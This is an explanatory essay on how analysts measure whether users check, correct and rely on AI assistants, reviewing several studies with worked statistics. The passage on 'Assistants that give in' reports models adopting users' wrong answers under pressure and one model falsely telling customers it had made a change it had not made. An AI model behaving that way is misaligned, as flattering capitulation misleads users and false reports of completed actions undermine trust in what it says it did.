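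A user who has stopped checking may not notice that the risk has risen. The rule counts only a check's benefit for the answer at hand, but users also learn from checking how reliable the assistant is. They may judge its reliability too quickly. One of the academics, who had received inaccurate quotations from ChatGPT before, checked one quotation in a summary, found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, and left the next two unchecked. If 15% of quotations were wrong, a single check would still find no error at least 85% of the time. Even if checks never missed an error, the user would have to see 44 answers in a row pass before being 95% confident that the error rate was below the 6.7% threshold. If checks missed half of all errors, the user would need 89.

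People who understand a subject can check answers faster and catch more errors, so they have more reason to check. For an expert who can find 90% of errors in one minute, the threshold in the example falls to 1.9%. For a novice who needs ten minutes and would find only 10% of errors, *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*) is 1.67, which is more than 1, so checking isn't worthwhile even if every answer is wrong. This novice would do better to ask someone else or not use the assistant for such questions. On this reasoning, experts should check more than novices at a given error rate.

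The academics' behaviour partly fits this. Visani Scozzi and colleagues report that people who knew a topic well noticed small discrepancies and went to the source, whereas those new to a topic often didn't verify at all. One participant assumed an unfamiliar term was probably useful because it was new to them. But knowledge also led people to skip checks, because they recognised the authors or concepts in an answer. A high verification rate could therefore come from an expert who can check easily or from someone who knows too little to recognise a correct answer.

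Many of the academics' decisions not to check were also reasonable. Six participants noticed inaccuracies and let them stand. One saw "GPT-4" in the summary of a paper that had used GPT-4V, a version that also accepts images, and decided the difference didn't matter. The same person did check where the paper's data came from, because the task was to understand the dataset. Six participants put off verification until they needed the information for a thesis, paper or other work. This makes sense if they never use most of what they read, since an error in a discarded idea does no harm. Visani Scozzi and colleagues object that the later check may never happen, and they cite research showing that information people first take to be true continues to influence their reasoning.

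Neither a half-hour session nor the log of a single conversation can show whether people later made the checks they postponed. Thinking aloud captures only the decisions people put into words, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't see most quick decisions not to verify. The study is therefore better evidence of why people check than of how often.

### Who checks, and whether it helps

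In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured checking both inside and outside the conversation. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and displayed a chatbot's answer beside each one. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited.

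Most participants either opened at least one ordinary web page for every question (82 people) or never opened any (63). The other 54 opened pages for only some questions. About 41% visited another AI tool at least once, such as a different chatbot or Google's AI summary, and 40% sent the supplied chatbot at least one message. Only 13% did none of these things.

People were not detectably more or less likely to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues conclude that verification depends mainly on the user and hardly at all on the answer. In their model of who opened web pages, differences between people account for about 90% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained, and differences between questions account for none.

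But that pattern doesn't show that people were checking without thinking. The researchers made the right and wrong answers similar in structure, and participants knew little about the topics, rating their familiarity at around 2 out of 7. Each question also carried the same 10p bonus. If participants can't tell risky answers from safe ones, and the stakes and the effort of checking are equal, then under the decision rule they should check all six or none. The experiment would have needed visible differences in risk or stakes to show whether people adjust to them. Participants were more likely to open web pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, which is some evidence that people do adjust.

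The people who never checked weren't necessarily complacent. The study paid £12.50 an hour, so a 10p bonus was worth about 29 seconds' pay. Even someone who knew half the answers were wrong, and whose checks never failed, would have gained an average of 5p per check, or about 14 seconds' pay. Few people can check an obscure fact that fast. Those who did check presumably wanted to be right for its own sake, or thought the researchers expected them to.

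With other factors held constant, participants whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about one fifteenth of the odds of opening a web page, but 2.7 times the odds of messaging the chatbot. This is a serious problem for a verification rate based on transcripts, because the transcripts would include the trusting users' questions to the chatbot but not the sceptical users' searches. The rate could therefore make the people who relied most on the chatbot look like the most diligent checkers.

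This result has two limitations. Some messages to the chatbot may not have been checks. Yazan and colleagues also treat trust as an existing attitude but measured it after the task, when people who had searched the web might already have caught the chatbot in a mistake and lost trust in it. Trust and web searching would be negatively correlated whether low trust led people to search or searching lowered their trust.

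Participants' accounts of their checking differed from the page records. In written comments, 115 people said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, and 33 said they always checked, but 82 had opened web pages for every question. Asking users how often they verify may be a poor substitute for observing them. The records aren't complete, though, because participants could delete addresses or use another window. Most people abandoned the survey after the introduction, which Yazan and colleagues attribute to the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual.

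The next table shows how each kind of activity was related to choosing the right answer. Each figure is the factor by which the odds of being right change for each additional standard deviation of activity, with other variables held constant. A figure of 1 means no association, and an asterisk marks figures that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Activity | All questions | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
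|---|---|---|---|
| Opening ordinary web pages | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
| Visiting other AI tools | 1.22* | 1.70* | 1.12 |
| Messaging the supplied chatbot | 1.22* | 1.19 | 1.25 |

Visiting other AI tools was associated with better answers, but opening more web pages wasn't. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI tool may be a good strategy, though their data support this only weakly. The association was clearest when the chatbot was already right. When it was wrong, which is when a check matters most, the association was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show whether the association differed between the two cases.

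The researchers also separated differences between people from changes within the same person. People who generally visited more AI tools were more accurate, but on average participants did no better on the questions for which they visited more tools than usual. If consulting another AI caused the higher accuracy, participants would probably have done better on those questions too. People who use several AI tools may be better at such questions for other reasons.

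Familiarity with the technology may be one of those reasons. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how well they knew seven terms, including "token" and "hallucination". People who knew the terms better were no more likely to check, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Each standard deviation of familiarity was associated with 1.5 times the odds of a right answer. These people may have been better at judging what they found. A verification rate would not measure this ability, and it would give higher scores for extra page visits that had no measurable benefit.

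### When a check points the wrong way

Web searching may have failed in this experiment partly because of the wrong answers the researchers had the chatbot give. For each question, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot said Venezuela. Wikipedia's list of megadiverse countries ranked Venezuela above Colombia, so checking there would have confirmed the mistake. Another question asked which animals other than primates were first shown to recognise themselves in mirrors. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous, and many pages wrongly call it the first.

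The experiment therefore shows that people struggle to catch errors that are also widespread online, but not that web searches are useless for ordinary questions. Yazan and colleagues cite *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), an experiment on medical questions in which web searches reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, although people with access to the AI still did worse than people without it.

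Searching can even strengthen a false belief. In five experiments cited by Yazan and colleagues, Aslett and colleagues (2024) found that searching online to evaluate news raised the probability of rating false or misleading articles as true by 18–22%. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results. Someone who searches for a rumour in its own wording will often find the pages that spread it. The search may reduce any doubts they had, and a record of their behaviour would show that they tried to verify the rumour.

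A check can also lead someone to reject good information. A chatbot connected to Consensus, a search tool for research, called a paper a "study". One of the academics then opened the paper's page in Consensus, which wrongly labelled it a systematic review. The academic distrusted the chatbot but believed the label, and discarded the paper because they weren't interested in systematic reviews.

The decision rule can include this risk. Let *f* be the chance that checking a right answer causes the user to abandon it, and suppose that doing so costs as much as accepting a wrong one. Checking then pays if

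*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L* > *c*.

In the earlier example, an *f* of 5% raises the threshold from 6.7% to 15.2%, so the user who was right to check at an error rate of 15% would now do slightly better not to. Most answers are right, so even a small chance of abandoning a right one adds up. The risk is probably small for someone who reruns a calculation and larger for someone who asks a model "are you sure?" and accepts its next answer.

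Doubt can also lead users to reject correct answers. When participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment thought a question was hard for the chatbot, they did better if its answer was wrong and worse if it was right. For each standard deviation increase in perceived difficulty, their odds of choosing the right answer were multiplied by 2.5 when the chatbot was wrong and by 0.21 when it was right. Much of their scepticism evidently came from a general doubt about the chatbot rather than an ability to spot its errors.

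People may also check the same amount but weigh the results differently. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave each participant either a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The warm style had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but participants had about twice the odds of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer if it came from the warm version. Yazan and colleagues think warmth makes people favour the chatbot when sources conflict. The evidence is modest because the effect on overall accuracy wasn't significant, but even a large influence of this kind wouldn't show up in a verification rate.

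### Checking an answer and learning from it

A user can catch an error without understanding the subject. A programmer may discover that a function crashes, ask the assistant to fix it, and never find out why it crashed. The experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) recorded how people used an assistant and tested what they understood afterward.

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio. Everyone could use the instructions and search the web, and half, chosen at random, could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. Afterwards, they all took a 27-point quiz without AI. It tested whether they could find errors in code, work out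 what code did, and explain the ideas behind the library.

Developers with the assistant scored an average of 50%, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic, where the study was done. The widely quoted 17-point gap comes from these figures, but the paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. With 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 1 to 7 points out of 27. However, a pilot with 20 developers also found lower scores with AI, by a larger margin. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time in the main study, although all of its users finished the second task and four people in the other group did not.

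The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI ran into more errors while working (a median of three, compared with one for developers with AI), and more of their errors involved Trio's main concepts. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people learned by resolving these errors themselves. If so, a test that the code passes at once may verify the code well but teach the developer little. But they didn't vary the number of errors people met, so this remains a hypothesis.

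They then watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers who had used AI into six patterns.

| Pattern | Developers | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
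| Left all the code to AI | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then left the code to AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to debug or verify code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The developers who kept asking the assistant to debug or verify code had the lowest scores, below even those who left everything to it. Counting requests for verification would probably have made them look like the most careful users in the study. The two developers who took finished code from the assistant and then asked questions about it had the highest scores. Until they began asking questions, they behaved almost exactly like those who left everything to the assistant.

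These groups are far too small to establish that asking for a verdict prevents learning or that asking for a reason promotes it, though both may be true. If one of the two top developers had scored 40 percentage points lower, the pair's average would have fallen to 66%, about the same as for people who asked only about concepts. Anthropic says that the analysis doesn't establish a causal link between the patterns of use and learning. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to the assistant, but the developers chose how to use it. Those who struggled with Trio would have had more errors to ask about and would also have done worse on the quiz, whatever they asked. The developers who asked for verdicts took an average of 31 minutes, close to the limit, which is consistent with this explanation.

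The label for the lowest-scoring group may also be misleading. Shen and Tamkin report that the four developers in this group made between 5 and 15 queries each, so at least 20 in total. But they classified only nine queries from all the AI users as debugging, a category that includes requests to confirm that code is correct. More than half of the group's queries must have been about something else, which makes it harder to attribute the low scores to requests for verification.

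The randomised comparison is much stronger evidence than the six patterns. It shows that, for this task, people with access to an assistant understood less immediately afterwards. It leaves open how much they would have remembered a month later and whether they would have caught up by using Trio in their jobs.

Labelling users by whether they asked for explanations wouldn't have identified the people who learned, because 21 of the 25 AI users with available recordings (84%) asked for at least one. Their questions also had different purposes. One developer asked for a brief overview of the idea behind the code, while another asked whether the code looked right so that they could move on to the next function. Biswas and Lin's scheme would count both messages as checking.

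## Corrections and what a correction rate leaves out

Corrections seem to be better evidence of judgement than checks, because a user who corrects an assistant commits to a view of their own, while a user can ask "are you sure?" without having one. But a correction rate counts users' mistaken objections along with their valid ones. The rate also depends on how many mistakes the assistant makes for users to correct.

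### Five reasons to object

Imagine that a tenant asks an assistant to summarise a lease and draft a letter to the landlord. The tenant's next message might be any of these:

- "The notice period is two months, not one." The tenant has read the lease and is correcting a fact.
- "I meant the lease on the shop, not the flat." The assistant misunderstood the request, so the tenant is restating it.
- "Actually, let's ask for repairs instead of a rent cut." The tenant has changed their mind.
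- "Make it less formal." The tenant is stating a preference.
- "The landlord can't keep any of the deposit." The lease and the law both allow it, so the tenant is disputing a right answer.

Only the first message shows that the tenant caught a factual error. The second also points to a mistake, but the tenant's vague request may have caused it. The third and fourth don't imply a mistake in the draft. They may be signs of independence, though, because a tenant who insists on their own aims keeps control over what the letter says.

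A careful reader can usually identify the middle three from the text alone. The first and last are much harder to tell apart because the tenant flatly contradicts the assistant in both, and only someone who has the lease and knows the law can judge which objection is right. Biswas and Lin's "challenging" label, for example, covers both.

Research on training models from users' reactions faces the same problem. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, while 17% contained negative feedback, such as pointing out an error. Some of the negative feedback was unjustified, as when users complained after a model correctly refused a sensitive request.

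*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) tested whether answers improved after negative feedback, using a scoring model to compare the assistant's answers before and after the user complained. The new answer scored higher 74% of the time when the scoring model took the complaint into account, but only 29% of the time when it didn't. Many users may have been adding requirements rather than correcting mistakes, in which case the new answer would suit them better but be a worse reply to the original question. The assistant may also have handled the complaints badly. A stronger model's answers scored higher than the original assistant's second attempts about 70% of the time, but the complaints seem to have contributed little to this. Even when the scoring model took the complaint into account, the stronger model's attempt to use the feedback scored higher than its own fresh answer to the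 original question only 44% of the time. The scoring model can be wrong, but these results give little support to the idea that a complaint usually identifies a fault.

### Hits and false alarms

Measuring how well a user corrects an assistant takes two rates with different denominators. The hit rate is the share of *wrong* answers that the user disputes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of *right* answers that the user disputes. The correction rate blends them in proportions that depend on the error base rate, the share of the assistant's answers that are wrong:

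correction rate = error base rate × hit rate + (1 − error base rate) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose users A and B each receive 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A disputes 9 of the wrong answers and 1 of the right ones, while B disputes 2 wrong answers and 8 right ones. With a better model, 4 of A's next 100 answers are wrong, and A disputes 3 of those and 1 right answer.

| User | Wrong answers disputed | Right answers disputed | Correction rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
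|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 20 | 1 of 80 | 10% | 45% | 1.25% | 2.1 |
| B | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| A, with the better model | 3 of 4 | 1 of 96 | 4% | 75% | 1.0% | 3.0 |

Users A and B have the same correction rate, but A's objections are nearly always right, while B's are no more accurate than objecting to answers at random. With the better model, A's correction rate falls by more than half while the hit rate rises from 45% to 75%. Someone who saw only the correction rate would probably conclude that A had become complacent.

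The last column, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two rates into a single measure of how well a user tells wrong answers from right ones. It comes from signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. The theory treats each answer as producing some level of suspicion in the user, who objects if it passes a threshold. Suspicion varies from answer to answer, but it is higher on average for wrong answers if the user has any ability to spot them. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

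d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For A, z(45%) is −0.13 and z(1.25%) is −2.24, so d′ is about 2.1. B's two rates are equal, so B's d′ is 0.

The theory also measures how reluctant a user is to object:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

This is 1.2 for A and 1.3 for B, so the two are about equally reluctant to dispute answers and differ almost entirely in how well they choose which ones to dispute. If A became less reluctant and disputed 10% of right answers, but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ still 2.1), A's hit rate would be 80%. In the original 100 answers, A would then catch 16 errors instead of 9 but raise 8 false alarms instead of 1, and the correction rate would rise from 10% to 24%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious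 missed errors and false alarms are, as it does for checking.

One person's hit rate becomes harder to measure as assistants improve. Given four errors, a user who still had a 45% chance of catching each one would catch at least three about 24% of the time, so A's apparent improvement could easily be luck. An analyst would have to follow A for much longer or combine the results of many users.

The analyst would also have to grade undisputed answers. Grading only the disputed ones would show that 90% of A's original objections were right, but not that A missed 11 errors among the other 90 answers. Suppose a thousand users behave like A, and the analyst grades 100 of their undisputed answers and finds 12 wrong. That 12% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the users' hit rate could be from roughly 35% to 63%. The analyst would have to grade several hundred more answers to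 narrow that range.

Grading can also be difficult. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that questions about life choices or ethics have no clear benchmark. For a long factual answer, the analyst can grade each claim separately. If a user disputes one false date in an answer but not its three other errors, that counts as one hit and three misses. Advice on whether to leave a job may have no agreed right answer to grade against.

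Logs miss some of the errors that users catch, just as they miss some checks. A user may fix a wrong date in their own copy, or close the chat because the answer is hopeless, and neither adds to the correction rate.

### How experiments measure reliance

Experimenters can avoid many of these problems because they know the right answers and can ask people for their own answers first. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. In each set of six questions, the AI's advice was right four times and wrong twice.

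The usual measures are easiest to compare on one example. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions in this way and never changes an answer that matches the AI's. The AI is right on 80 questions. The person starts out right on 50 of these and wrong on the other 30, and switches to the AI's answer on 24 of those 30. The AI is wrong on the remaining 20 questions. The person starts out wrong on 10 of these and right on the other 10, and switches to the AI's answer on 3 of the 10 they had right.

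The last column of the table shows how many of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used each measure.

| Measure | Formula | Example | Needs initial answer? | Needs the truth? | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 87 of 100 (87%) | No | No | 8 |
| Switch fraction | answers switched to match the AI's ÷ initial disagreements | 27 of 40 (68%) | Yes | No | 7 or 8 |
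| Weight of advice | change in the person's estimate ÷ initial distance from the AI's estimate | – | Yes | No | 1 |
| Overreliance | wrong AI answers accepted ÷ wrong AI answers | 13 of 20 (65%) | No | Yes | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI right | 24 of 30 (80%) | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was initially right and the AI wrong | 7 of 10 (70%) | Yes | Yes | 9 |

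(For the switch fraction, the review's text says 8 studies but its list contains 7.)

Weight of advice is for numerical estimates:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |advice − initial estimate|.

If someone guesses that a journey takes 40 minutes, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 55, the weight of advice is their 15-minute shift divided by the 20-minute gap between the first two estimates, or 0.75. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints this fraction upside down, which would give 1.33. Weight of advice measures how far the AI moved someone, but not whether it moved them closer to the truth.

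Overreliance has more than one definition. In the table, it is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person accepts. The formula in the review's appendix instead divides the number of times a person abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one by all initial disagreements. The example gives 65% by the first definition and 7.5% (3 out of 40) by the second, so two studies could report very different levels of overreliance for people who behaved identically.

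RAIR and RSR exclude questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because someone who already had the right answer didn't need to rely on the AI. They therefore also exclude the 10 questions on which the person and the AI made the same mistake. As a result, the person has an RSR of 70%, which looks fairly good, despite having accepted 65% of the AI's wrong answers. These shared mistakes may be the hardest to catch, because the AI has confirmed what the person already believed.

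The most common measure in the review was the accuracy of people's final answers, which 16 of the 22 studies used. In the example, the person gets 60% right alone and 81% with the AI, but someone who accepted every AI answer would get 80%. Accuracy alone barely distinguishes between these two people, although the first rejected 7 wrong AI answers and the second rejected none.

These measures are also hard to calculate for one person. In He and colleagues' experiment, only two questions in each set came with wrong advice, so a person's RSR for a set could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Someone who initially got both of those questions wrong would have no RSR.

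Ordinary logs rarely contain the data needed for the formulas. People often ask a question because they don't have an answer yet, so there is no initial answer to record. Logs don't include the correct answer, and they often don't include the user's final decision, so even the agreement fraction may be impossible to calculate.

A developer could ask users to write down their own answer first, but this would probably change how they behave. In an experiment cited by He and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues used this step, among others, to make people think harder, and found that such steps reduced overreliance. In 20 of the 22 studies in the review, people first decided for themselves, so these studies may underestimate how readily people accept AI answers in everyday use.

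The correction rate may also make overconfidence look like independence. He and colleagues' main finding was that participants who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than those who judged their performance accurately, and tended to reject advice they should have taken. In a chat, such people would presumably object more often, which would raise their correction rate.

### Students with no initial answer

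In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure reliance without using students' initial answers. They argue that students who are still learning may consult AI before they have any answer of their own, so measures such as RAIR and RSR don't apply. In autumn 2023, they gave university students a quiz application with ChatGPT built in, to use during the first half hour of their study sessions. The study covers 315 conversations with 182 students, each conversation about one quiz question in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics or public health.

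Zheng and colleagues asked four yes-or-no questions about each conversation: whether ChatGPT was factually correct, whether it addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed its advice, and whether the student's final answer was right. Four such questions would normally have 16 combinations of answers, but the researchers define incorrect advice as irrelevant, which leaves 12. The table groups the conversations by the quality of the advice.

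| ChatGPT's advice | Followed, right | Followed, wrong | Not followed, right | Not followed, wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 | 212 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 | 47 |
| Incorrect | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 | 56 |

Zheng and colleagues point out that students more often ignored good advice and got the question wrong (46 conversations) than followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer (13 conversations). They conclude that the students did not over-rely on AI and thought critically about the problems. But the first count is larger because ChatGPT was usually right. Students received correct and relevant advice in 212 conversations and incorrect advice in only 56, so the two failures happened at nearly the same rate (22% and 23%).

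If not following advice counts as rejecting it, the figures also give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Students rejected 26 of the 56 incorrect pieces of advice (46%, the hit rate) and 81 of the 212 correct and relevant ones (38%, the false-alarm rate). This gives a d′ of 0.2, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance. So although these students rejected a lot of advice, there is little evidence that they could tell good advice from bad.

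However, the labels may be too unreliable to support a firm conclusion. Students who followed incorrect advice got the quiz question right in 17 of 30 cases (57%), slightly more often than those who followed correct and relevant advice (65 of 131, or 50%). This is possibly because Zheng and colleagues counted ChatGPT as incorrect if it contradicted itself, so a student could have followed the better of two conflicting answers. GPT-4o supplied the first three labels and agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time, but the comparison involved fewer than 30 conversations.

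"Following" advice is also hard to define. In one example, a student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, and ChatGPT correctly replied that the change in entropy is the heat divided by the temperature. The student then divided 100 by 20 instead of 293, probably because they used the temperature in degrees Celsius rather than kelvins. Zheng and colleagues classify this as following correct advice but failing to apply it, yet in explaining the example they write that the student did not follow the advice.

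Zheng and colleagues also tried to predict whether students had followed the advice, using the students' behaviour and the text of the conversations. Their best models were right in 78% of test conversations, compared with 52% for always guessing that the student had followed the advice. The most useful predictor was how closely the student's messages resembled the quiz question. Logs therefore contain some information about whether people accept advice, even when they don't say so, but an analyst using these models would mislabel more than one conversation in five.

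Many students stopped using ChatGPT without objecting to anything. Nearly half (87 of 182) used it for only one question, and the most common outcomes for these students were failures. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a bad first experience may have put some students off, while others may not have needed help. The correction rate doesn't show when a student gives up on the assistant, whatever the reason.

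### Assistants that give in

An analyst who doesn't know the truth could count a correction as valid if the assistant accepts it. This works only if the assistant accepts right corrections more readily than wrong ones. *Correction or Manipulation?*, an October 2026 preprint by Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, tested this in seven models.

They first asked each model questions in subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics, and kept those it answered the same way every time. From these, they chose up to 150 that the model got right and up to 150 that it got wrong. A scripted user then pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer if it was right, and towards the right answer if it was wrong. The user gave no reasoning. In some conversations, the user only disagreed, sometimes after stating an occupation. In others, the user named a textbook, which was real when the user was right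 and invented when the user was wrong. The user tried up to three times, in increasingly forceful language, and stopped if the model gave in.

The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each model adopted the user's answer.

| Model | Disagreement, user right | Disagreement, user wrong | Textbook, user right | Textbook, user wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 39.5 | 2.8 | 69.7 | 14.0 |
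| GPT-6 Luna | 46.0 | 4.0 | 66.7 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.1 | 55.3 | 92.7 | 97.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 83.0 | 52.7 | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 83.9 | 55.5 | 90.5 | 80.7 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 89.6 | 74.0 | 85.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.1 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 96.0 |

Basta and colleagues calculated d′ for the models, counting a hit when a model gave in to a user who was right and a false alarm when it gave in to one who was wrong. The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek and the Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama gave in so often that its d′ could not be estimated reliably. The pressure caused Llama to give in, since it changed only 4% of its right answers when the user simply asked it to double-check.

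These differences would greatly affect what an analyst could learn about users A and B, who each disputed 10 of their original 100 answers. Assume that both users also proposed their own answers, and that B's was right whenever the assistant's was wrong. With Llama's acceptance rates, both logs would show about ten accepted corrections, but A would end up with about 12 wrong answers instead of 20, and B with about 26. With GPT-6 Luna's rates, the assistant would accept about 4 of A's objections and 1 of B's, so the analyst could at least guess from its reactions which user was more often right.

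When a model gives in to a user's objection, the odds that the user was right are multiplied by the model's acceptance rate for right users divided by its rate for wrong ones. When the user simply disagreed, this factor was 11.5 for GPT-6 Luna, 1.4 for DeepSeek and 1.0 for Llama. If B objects and Luna gives in, the chance that B was right rises from 20% to 74%. With DeepSeek it rises to 26%, and with Llama it stays at 20%. When the user cited a textbook, DeepSeek's factor was 0.95, so its agreement was, if anything, slight evidence that the user was wrong.

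A user may be right even if the model doesn't change its answer. GPT-6 Luna kept its wrong answer in 54% of the conversations in which a user rightly disagreed. Users who are right may then have to repeat themselves, which raises their correction rate if the analyst counts every message. Repetition also helps users who are wrong. When users only repeated their proposed answer, up to five times, Luna switched to that answer for 83% of users who were right and 25% of those who were wrong.

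A developer can change these figures even if users behave the same way. Basta and colleagues told GPT-6 Luna to treat insistence and claims of expertise as reasons to recheck its answer, and to change it only if the recheck or a sound argument supported doing so. When users claimed expertise, the share of wrong users who got the model to change its answer fell from 6.7% to 0.7%, but the share of right users who did so also fell, from 61% to 32%. A company that added such an instruction could see successful corrections roughly halve, even if users objected to the same answers as before.

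An assistant may also claim to have made a correction when it has not. In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents who could change a customer's email address only after a system had verified the customer. Ministral 3 8B falsely told 20% of verified customers that it had made the change. Five of the seven models never made the change without verification, including Llama, which had given in to almost everyone in the first experiment. So a model that easily abandons its answers may still follow rules about what it is allowed to do.

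The exact acceptance rates probably don't apply to everyday chats. Real users often give reasons, and a model that rejects a bare assertion may accept a sound argument. Basta and colleagues also left out questions the models answered inconsistently, on which a model might accept corrections more easily. Some of the gap between the two rates may also reflect how hard the questions were, because the questions a model got right were different from those it got wrong.

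An analyst can grade the disputed answer and the user's proposed correction against an outside source instead of relying on the assistant's reactions. But those reactions may also affect users. Someone whose objections always succeed gets no sign from the assistant that some were wrong, and may come to object more often and with less reason. Basta and colleagues' users followed a script, so testing for this effect would require a study that follows real people over time.

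## How the sophistication of a question is scored

Users check or correct an answer only after receiving it, but they ask a question first, so an analyst who scores questions can include users who never dispute anything. The usual reasoning is that people who think for themselves ask more demanding questions. But "demanding" can refer to a question's wording, the knowledge needed to follow it, the work it asks the assistant to do, or the thought the user put into it. Only the last is evidence of epistemic independence, and logs don't record it. Anyone who uses query complexity as a proxy therefore has to assume that the user's thought correlates with one of the other three.

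| Scale | What it is based on | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The text of the prompt | A number of words |
| Readability formula | The length of words and sentences | A school grade |
| Keyword list | Words such as "compare" or "justify" | A count or a level |
| Bloom's taxonomy | The mental work the prompt asks for | One of six levels |
| Years of education | A model's estimate of the schooling needed to follow the text | A number of years |
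| Typology of purpose | What the user seems to want | A category |
| Open-ended grading | A model's overall judgement, often of the whole conversation | A grade, such as 1 to 10 |

### Words, sentences and cue words

Word counts are easy to obtain, but pasted text distorts them. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) followed 14 undergraduates who used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner" in a statistics course in spring 2025. The students' 442 prompts averaged 197 words, but students most often pasted in their draft answers and asked something like "are all of my answers correct?", so the high average doesn't show that they wrote long, carefully framed questions.

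Readability formulas use the length of words and sentences. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, which researchers developed for US Navy manuals, gives an American school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59.

A computer can apply the Flesch-Kincaid grade-level formula to millions of prompts at almost no cost, and the results are easy to reproduce, but the formula works badly on text as short as a typical question. "Why does this fail?" gets a grade of −2.2, which is below the first year of school. Changing "fail" to "malfunction" raises the grade to 3.7, although the question is the same.

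A keyword list picks out words that teachers associate with demanding work, such as "analyse", "justify" and "evaluate". A simple list does not account for how people use these words, so "Don't evaluate the treaty, just list the dates" would count as a request for evaluation.

### Bloom's levels and who does the work

The revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals, has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. A person or a language model classifies each prompt by the level of work it requires. Zahra and colleagues follow a common view that critical thinking belongs to the top three levels.

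Anthropic used the taxonomy in a 2025 report on how students use Claude. According to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*, 39.8% of prompts fell into "create", 30.2% into "analyse", 10.9% into "apply" and 10% into "understand". That leaves at most about 9% for "remember" and "evaluate" combined, even though "evaluate" is the level closest to judging an answer for oneself.

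The students set these tasks and Claude carried them out, which is why The Decoder describes the students as delegating higher-order thinking. If a teacher had set the tasks for the students, the same figures would suggest that the students were doing a lot of demanding work. A student who asks for a finished essay and one who asks for a diagram of an experiment they have designed are both making requests at the "create" level, though the second has done much more of the creating.

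Requests at the lower levels are also hard to interpret. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study by Fu and Hiniker, who found that students reading with AI may increasingly leave lower-level understanding to it, which suggests more passive engagement. Researchers have seen signs of offloading in requests at both ends of the scale, so an analyst needs to know which parts of the work the user did themselves to interpret a Bloom level.

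### Years of education

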